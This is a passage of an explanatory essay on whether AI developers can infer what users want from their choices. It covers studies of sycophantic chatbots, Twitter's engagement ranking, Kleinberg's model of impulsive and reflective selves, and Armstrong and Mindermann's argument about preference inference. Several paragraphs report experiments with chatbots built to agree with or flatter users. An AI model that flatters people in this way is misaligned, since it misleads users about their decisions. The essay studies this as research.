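The participants who chose had exchanged only a few messages with each AI, so they couldn't know what longer use would be like. To find out, Ibrahim and colleagues had people discuss personal matters with an assigned AI 12 times over three weeks. At the end, those with the sycophantic AI were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They were nearly as inclined to seek advice from the AI as from friends and family, but they spent no less time with other people. The effects were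 small, and the researchers had chosen topics for which agreement could be harmful, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found much less demand for agreement. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. Before some decisions they talked to an ordinary chatbot, and before others to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning, compared with 77% for the other chatbot.

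People rated the more sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again. Their answer about using it again had a small chance of real consequences, because it determined which chatbot a randomly selected 1% of participants got later. The preference is weak and borderline statistically significant, but the results don't suggest that people wanted more agreement.

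The ordinary chatbot also made people's choices more similar. Without AI, the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were about one standard deviation apart, and talking to the chatbot reduced this gap by about a fifth. In a separate survey, 82% of experts had predicted that the gap would widen. The more sycophantic chatbot did not clearly widen or narrow the gap.

These results are compatible, because people may enjoy some agreement without wanting a chatbot to add more, and they may want it more after a quarrel than when dividing up a budget. A developer who learned from the accountant's choices after a quarrel that she likes agreement could easily be wrong to assume that she also wants it when discussing her investments.

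### Posts people click on and posts they say they want

Social media companies have relied on behaviour for much longer than AI developers have. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied Twitter's ranking algorithm, which predicted what people would engage with, for example by replying to a post or lingering on it. In February 2023, they collected the first ten posts that the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Users then saw all the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

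Overall, people liked the algorithm's posts slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political posts less than the recent political posts, by 0.18. The algorithm's posts also expressed more anger and more hostility towards political opponents, and left readers with a worse opinion of those opponents. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm chose their posts. Time spent therefore seems to have been a fair guide to what users wanted overall, but a poor guide to which political posts they wanted.

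The researchers then ranked each person's posts, about 20 of them, by what the person said they wanted. The new top ten posts were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because they included fewer from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. So people's stated wishes were partisan too. Milli and colleagues point out that users might have welcomed polite posts from their opponents if the small pool had contained more of them. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile posts sharply reduced hostility without increasing people's exposure to their own side.

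### Two selves, one record of clicks

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how a well-meaning company could mistake what users choose for what they want. They compare the company to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it, when the guest was hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

Their mathematical model divides a person into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. After each post, it remains interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, it wants to leave, but each post has a probability p of tempting the impulsive self into viewing another. Each post is worth v on average while the reflective self is interested and nothing afterwards. The time it takes is always worth W, because the person could be doing something else. This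 gives:

expected posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the posts she wants to view and the second covers the extra ones. If the expected benefit is negative, she doesn't open the app.

Suppose a post is worth 3 to the accountant and her time is worth 2. The table shows what happens as the company changes her feed.

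| Feed | q | p | Posts viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4/5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds her interest longer | 5/6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| More tempting | 4/5 | 1/2 | 6 | 3 |
| Even more tempting | 4/5 | 2/3 | 7 | 1 |
| Too tempting | 4/5 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third feeds both raise her viewing from five posts to six, but one makes her better off and the other worse off. A company that records only how long she stays can't tell them apart. If it keeps making the feed more tempting, her viewing will rise until she suddenly stops using the app. In the last row, she would view eight posts if she opened the app, for a net benefit of −1, so she stays away.

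In this model, the user's reflective self decides whether to open the app, so companies can still learn something from whether she returns that they can't learn from how long she stays. Kleinberg and colleagues also note that tempting posts can be good ones. But they assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. Someone who thinks people are often too hard on themselves about wasting time could reject that assumption, and click data couldn't prove them wrong.

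### One choice, two opposite goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a more general version of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as having goals and a "planner", which is the way she turns those goals into actions, including any mistakes. An observer has to work out both the goals and the planner from her actions alone.

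Suppose the accountant takes the job in the city. The table gives two explanations for her choice, with numbers for how well each job serves her goals.

| Account | City job | Job near home | How she chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants success and chooses well | 10 | 4 | takes the higher number | city |
| She wants to avoid success and always chooses badly | −10 | −4 | takes the lower number | city |

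The second account reverses both her goals and her way of choosing, so both accounts predict exactly the same behavior, and watching her for longer can't show which is right. But they imply opposite advice, because an AI acting on the second account would try to keep her away from the city.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit the same evidence by picking the simplest. That doesn't work here, because the second account is just the first with two minus signs added, so it is almost as simple. Some even simpler accounts are useless, such as one in which her only goal is to do exactly what she does, which means she never makes a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann give an informal argument that a realistic account would have to be more complicated, because it would need to specify each of her biases and its strength.

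Armstrong and Mindermann accept that nobody would believe the second account, and that people regularly judge one another's mistakes and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about goals and rationality that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. They hope a few modest assumptions will be enough for an AI to infer the rest from data.

One such assumption is that people choose what is better for them more often than what is worse. This rules out the reversed account, and the Bradley-Terry model behind many reward models already assumes it. But that model treats mistakes as random. If the accountant regularly picks flattering replies and later wishes she hadn't, her choices will be counted as evidence that she wants flattery. A developer who assumes that people tend to overrate flattery could correct for this, but would have to decide how much they overrate it.

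What people say is also evidence of what they value. If the accountant says she wants to get ahead, anyone defending the reversed account has to assume that she says the opposite of what she wants. But speech is also behaviour, so her statement helps only if people usually mean what they say. That is reasonable to assume about careers, but less so about topics like prejudice.

Even when people say what they value, observers can disagree about which of their choices are mistakes. Someone who turns down a gamble with a higher average payout than the alternative may be reasoning badly, or may simply dislike risk. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, describe two kinds of AI agent that would treat this person differently. One acts as the person's representative and copies their caution. The other is a tool, and its developers set or limit its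 attitude to risk so that it gets good results.

### What people endorse and what they would buy

People's statements can also conflict because they answer different questions. In 2016, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan published surveys of Americans about driverless cars in unavoidable crashes. In one survey, about three-quarters of participants considered it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. People wanted others to buy cars that would minimise deaths, but for themselves they preferred a car that always protected its passengers. They also disapproved of laws requiring cars to sacrifice passengers to minimise deaths.

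The moral judgement and the purchase decision were both stated preferences about imaginary situations. The first was about what is right for everyone, and the second was about what people would want for themselves. Since nobody bought a car, the difference between the two answers doesn't show a gap between what people say and what they do.

The two answers can be consistent. A parent can believe that fewer people would die if all cars minimised deaths, and still not want to be the only one whose car would sacrifice her children. Real purchases wouldn't show which answer is closer to her values, because she can choose only her own car, not the rule for everyone else's.

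The same could be true of chatbots. The accountant may think that AI should challenge people who are in the wrong, but still want her own chatbot to take her side. Her choice of chatbot would be evidence of what she wants for herself, but a developer would have to ask her which default she would want for millions of users.

### Does reflection settle the matter?

If the accountant considered both answers together, she might reconcile them. A person can adjust her principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit together, and the philosopher John Rawls called the result "reflective equilibrium". Armstrong and Mindermann object that nobody has defined the process precisely enough for a machine to follow.

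People may also reach different conclusions depending on how they reflect. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of questions changed what people said about their values. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, some people changed their minds after hearing arguments about the rational way to choose between lotteries. They may have understood the problem better or simply been persuaded.

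Talking with an AI can itself be a form of reflection. Cheng and colleagues' participants spent eight turns thinking about a conflict, and how guilty they felt at the end depended on which AI they had talked to. Their considered views would mostly have shown which AI they got. The Twitter study points to another limit. People who judged posts one at a time, away from their feeds, still preferred their own political side, so time to think may remove impulses without removing prejudice.

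Reflection is still useful for the narrower purpose of checking whether a person stands by a particular choice once she knows how it turned out. A month after the accountant picked the reply that praised her plan, a developer could show her both replies again, with the arguments for each in random order. If she still prefers the praise whichever argument she reads first, the developer has good reason to trust her choice. If her answer depends on the order, she probably has no settled preference for the AI to follow.
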